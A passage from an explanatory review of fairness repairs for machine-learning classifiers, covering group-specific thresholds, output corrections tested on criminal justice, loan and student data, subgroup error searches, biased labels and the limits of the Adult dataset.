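- a hypothetical service for 1,000 teachers' appeals at risk of going unfunded on a donations website

In each case, a model ranked the candidates, and the researchers measured its precision, the share of those selected who had the problem. They then set a separate score threshold for each group so that help would reach the same share of people with the problem in every group, without changing the total number selected. They chose the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one.

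The original models substantially favoured one group. In the Kansas data, the chosen models reached a 40 to 100% larger share of the white people who would return to jail than of the Black people who would. The separate thresholds made the two shares nearly equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in all four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this works because so few people are selected. Candidates just above and just below a high cutoff are about equally likely to need help. Suppose the county moves 20 of its 500 places from people with a 50% risk to people with a 48% risk. On average, it then reaches 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 fewer people who would have returned to jail, which lowers precision by 0.08 percentage points. A bank that approves a third of its applicants sets its cutoff further down the ranking,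 where the same adjustment may lower precision more.

The accuracy lost also depends on the fairness measure. A perfect classifier would reach everyone in need in both groups, so equalizing the share of people in need who are reached would not reduce its accuracy, unlike equalizing approval rates. The results of Rodolfa and colleagues are therefore compatible with Kamiran and Calders's theorem, but they offer little evidence that a bank could achieve statistical parity without losing accuracy.

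Other work searches for models that do well on both accuracy and fairness. *Search-based Automatic Repair for Fairness and Accuracy in Decision-making Software* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to repair, and *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) uses it to build random forests. FairRF varies the forest's settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and the share of training records in which it swaps the protected attribute, relabeling men as women and women as men. An evolutionary algorithm searches the 13,230 possible combinations by repeatedly keeping and recombining those with the best accuracy and the smallest gaps. The owner can then choose among forests, none of which is worse than another on both accuracy and fairness.

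Across 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, d'Alosio and Moussa report results that are significantly fairer than those of ordinary classifiers, with about the same predictive performance. But they write in one passage that the program scores candidate forests on validation records, and in another that it scores them on test records. If it used the test records, the results are too favourable, because the search would have picked forests that happened to do well on those records. Swapping the protected attribute also does little about other attributes that reveal it.

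### Whether output corrections hold on new records

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) is the most varied recent test of output correction. It applies one tool, which sets separate thresholds for each group, to data on criminal justice, incomes, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades. Two of its eight evaluations use the same law school data.

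The tool narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the gap was below 0.05. For farm loans, one model's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Such a small gap leaves little to correct, and an adjustment based on one set of records can easily overshoot on another.

Some of the failures came from choosing the thresholds on the training records. Random forests had learned these almost perfectly, with 100% accuracy on the school grades and 99.6% on the health data, so their scores there were a poor guide to new people. Narla repeated the tests with thresholds chosen on records held back from training:

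| Data | Original gap | Thresholds from training records | Thresholds from held-back records |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Health care | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The school data has only 395 records, so part of the improvement there is probably luck. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which fit their training records less closely, holding records back made the repair somewhat less effective. But the forest results suggest that a repair may not hold on new data if it counts training records at the leaves of large trees, as FairRepair and leaf flipping can.

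Tiny groups caused most of the other failures. Narla measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, but the COMPAS test records included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A different decision for that one person could move the gap from one extreme to the other. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps.

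Changes in accuracy ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 15.9 percentage points. On the law school data, three models closed at least 96% of the gap, but gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy, logistic regression 14.8 and the random forest only 1.0. The repair may not have caused all of this loss, because the tool chose thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, which gives the rare bar exam failures as much weight as the many passes, while the original models were optimised for ordinary accuracy. Narla did not test unrepaired models with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the repair.

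Rodolfa and colleagues found that a correction can also hold up over time, at least for large groups. Results varied much more from one period to the next for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each Kansas cohort, than for Black people.

### Reaching parity by making people worse off

The bank can reach the same ratio of women's to men's approval rates by approving 48 more women or by turning down 90 more men, so an owner needs to check the rates themselves. FairRepair closed most of the gap on the Adult dataset by raising the women's rate, but other repairs have closed gaps by making nearly everyone worse off.

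One of Narla's models, which predicted which borrowers would default, originally flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would therefore refuse poorer borrowers much more often than before the correction.

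McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, found something similar at a public college in Ontario. The college bought software that predicts which new students will complete their programme, and advisers contact those whom it expects to fail. Since the college can't alter the vendor's model, McConvey and colleagues built a replica from the college's records and tried six output corrections on 42,138 students whose records had played no part in training. These are results for four of them, with residency as the protected attribute:

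| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | – |
| One new threshold for everybody | 79.4% | 91.6% | 2.2% |
| Relabelling uncertain cases | 71.3% | 92.1% | 2.7% |
| Relabelling cases that seem biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Same target rate for each group | 47.0% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

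Both relabelling methods widened the gap. McConvey and colleagues had programmed them to favour the smaller group, the international students, on the assumption that it was disadvantaged, but that group already had the better predictions. When the researchers set the program for uncertain cases to favour the group with the lower rate instead, the gap shrank from 16.1 points to 8.6. The program then missed 49.9% of the domestic students who would go on to fail, up from 43.8%.

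Only the shared target rate came close to parity, by predicting failure for more than half of the students. McConvey and colleagues write that it works by "equalizing harm rather than benefit". Judging by the error rates they report, accuracy fell from about 84% to 64%. Advisers at the college could contact perhaps 8 to 25% of students, so a list of half the students would be useless.

A correction for gender gave successful men and women almost the same chance of a correct prediction, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everybody. The model then missed 84% of failing women, up from 56%, and 73% of failing men, up from 41%. These students would never appear on an adviser's list. A bank that corrected its loan decisions this way would approve far more people who can't repay.

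The study is limited evidence about commercial systems. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the vendor's model, and they had to adapt several of the methods to work without access to that model. The widened gaps come partly from those adaptations.

### Other fairness measures and other groups

A method's effect on one measure is a poor predictor of its effect on others. Islam and colleagues found that methods generally had unpredictable effects on measures they did not target. In Narla's tests on the health data, logistic regression cut the gap in approval rates by 81% when that was the goal, but cut the gap in error rates by only 12% when the goal was equalized odds. On the school grades, gradient boosting showed the reverse pattern, cutting the approval gap by 9% and the error gap by 64%.

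Islam and colleagues report that output corrections also tend to treat similar individuals differently. Repairs that ignore causes often worsened causal measures of discrimination, even as approval rates converged.

Small groups gain the least from repair. The Ontario test data included 42 students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, which combines non-binary students with those who gave no answer. Before correction, the model correctly identified 66.7% of the successful students in this group, compared with 96.6% of successful women and 93.1% of successful men. Most of the corrections left the group well behind women and men. The exceptions were the correction that predicted success for nearly everyone and the one that predicted failure for half.

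An owner can check only the groups that come to mind, unless a program looks for others. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, describes one that looks for kinds of people for whom a model's predictions are worse. To check age, it sorts the n test records from youngest to oldest and works out each person's error R, the prediction minus the true outcome. It then adds up the differences from the average error R̄ in that order and divides by the standard deviation s of the errors times √n:

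W = Σ(R − R̄) / (s√n)

If errors are unrelated to age, this running total stays near zero, and W goes beyond 1.358 in either direction only 5% of the time. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 applicants and s is 0.4. If the errors for the youngest 200 average 0.1 too high, the total reaches 20, and W is 20 / (0.4 × 31.6) = 1.58. Because this is above 1.358, the program splits the records at that age and searches each part again, which lets it find combinations such as young people who rent. A similar calculation with squared errors finds groups for whom the predictions are right on average but unusually erratic.

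Running such a search before and after a repair would show whether the repair had shifted errors onto a group nobody was monitoring. The mathematics requires test records that are independent of the model, so the bank should not run the search on its training records.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these losses assume that the labels are right. If a bank's past refusals of women were unfair, a repaired classifier that approves those women is more accurate than its score suggests. Let c be the share of changed decisions that correct a wrong label. If the original classifier agreed with the labels on all the decisions in question, then

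change in true accuracy = (2c − 1) × share of decisions changed

Closing the bank's gap by approving 80 more women changes 8% of its decisions. Measured against the labels, accuracy always falls by eight points. The true change depends on how many of the 80 deserved a loan:

| Deserved a loan | Change in measured accuracy | Change in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | −8 points | +8 points |
| 40 | −8 points | 0 |
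| 20 | −8 points | −4 points |
| 0 | −8 points | −8 points |

The measured accuracy loss therefore overstates the real loss if any of the labels the repair overrides are wrong. If more than half of them are wrong, the repair improves true accuracy.

But nobody knows c, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An owner could therefore use the same argument to excuse any loss of accuracy, including one caused by a bad repair. Even when the labels are biased, a repair may not find the right people. If 80 of the bank's 320 refused women deserved loans and the repair picked 80 of the 320 at random, it would find only 20 of them, and true accuracy would fall by four points.

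Better evidence has to come from outside the records. A bank could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays, though this costs money. In hiring, researchers run audit studies, sending employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues that used such data to check a repair. Resampling the hiring records seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using the audit data.

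Even a label that records an event may not mean what it seems to. McConvey and colleagues call the Ontario college's label for student success "an institutional artifact, not a neutral fact about students". The college counted students as unsuccessful if they failed, ran out of money or transferred elsewhere, and some of those counted as successful may have succeeded only because an adviser stepped in.

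The argument from biased labels is weakest for the Adult dataset. A woman whose record shows an income below $50,000 usually did earn less than that, so predicting otherwise is a mistake even if her employer underpaid her. FairRepair's 5.8-point loss of accuracy on Adult therefore mostly reflects real errors in predicting income.

### The trouble with Adult

Much of the evidence on repair still comes from Adult. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the field's standard tests in practice, despite their problems.

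Adult's cutoff of $50,000 is arbitrary, and the measured unfairness depends on it. In the example of quantile repair, five men earn 30, 42, 56, 64 and 90 thousand dollars and five women earn 20, 30, 40, 48 and 60 thousand. With a cutoff of 50, three men and one woman count as high earners, so the ratio of women to men is 0.33. Lowering the cutoff to 35 raises the ratio to 0.75, and lowering it to 25 raises it to 0.8. A method that removes a lot of unfairness at one cutoff may therefore have much less to remove at another.

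The high cutoff also makes poor classifiers look accurate, because predicting a low income for everyone scores 75.2%. Several of the fair trees and forests in earlier experiments scored little more than that. Pradhan and colleagues found household incomes in some records, and these account for part of the gap between men and women.

*Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced new datasets to replace Adult, built from more recent American census surveys. Narla sampled 100,000 records from one that has about 1.6 million. The best classifier reached 75.6% accuracy, about ten points below typical results on Adult. Output correction for race lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and it narrowed the gap for all three models once Narla set aside the smallest groups.

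### What extra computing time buys

Exact methods search for the best possible repair, while greedy ones take the most promising step each time. For small trees, their accuracy differs only modestly. FairOCT took hours to gain up to 2.8 points over leaf relabelling, while DPF gained 2.4 points on Adult in less than a second, so a better algorithm can matter more than a longer run.

For a single large tree, an exact solver has almost nothing to gain over ranking the leaves. Suppose the greedy program flips leaves in order of parity gained per unit of accuracy lost, and stops when it reaches the limit. Just before the last flip, it has lost no more accuracy than the best possible set of flips would, because no other leaves offer a better rate of exchange. Its total loss is therefore at most

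loss of the best set + loss from the last leaf

Zhang and colleagues' largest single tree had 5,521 paths for 45,000 records, or about eight records per path. Flipping a leaf with eight records can lower accuracy by at most 8 / 45,000, or 0.02 percentage points. Even if the last leaf flipped had 450 records, flipping it would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. FairRepair's advantage on such a tree comes from giving men and women separate decisions and limiting how many decisions change. A greedy program could also use separate decisions.

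A longer search can reduce the number of changed decisions. In Kanamori's tests on German Credit, a five-hour search changed about half as many decisions as a three-minute one. With FairRepair, a tighter α also preserved more decisions, but took little extra time.

More elaborate methods are not always worth using. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried picking the best model for each group and combining them, but the result was no more precise than one model with separate thresholds, and it was less fair to the small Hispanic group. McConvey and colleagues had to abandon a seventh method, which uses dynamic programming to merge the rankings of two groups. Its running time grew roughly as n^2.36, so ten times as many students would take about 230 times as long, and they estimated that the full set of records would take months.

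In a forest, flips in different trees interact, so the limit on the greedy program's extra loss no longer applies. An exact solver could have an advantage there. Abebe and colleagues did not compare their greedy program with FairRepair, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Measuring it would require running both programs on the same forest with the same fairness limit, then comparing the results on test records that neither had used.
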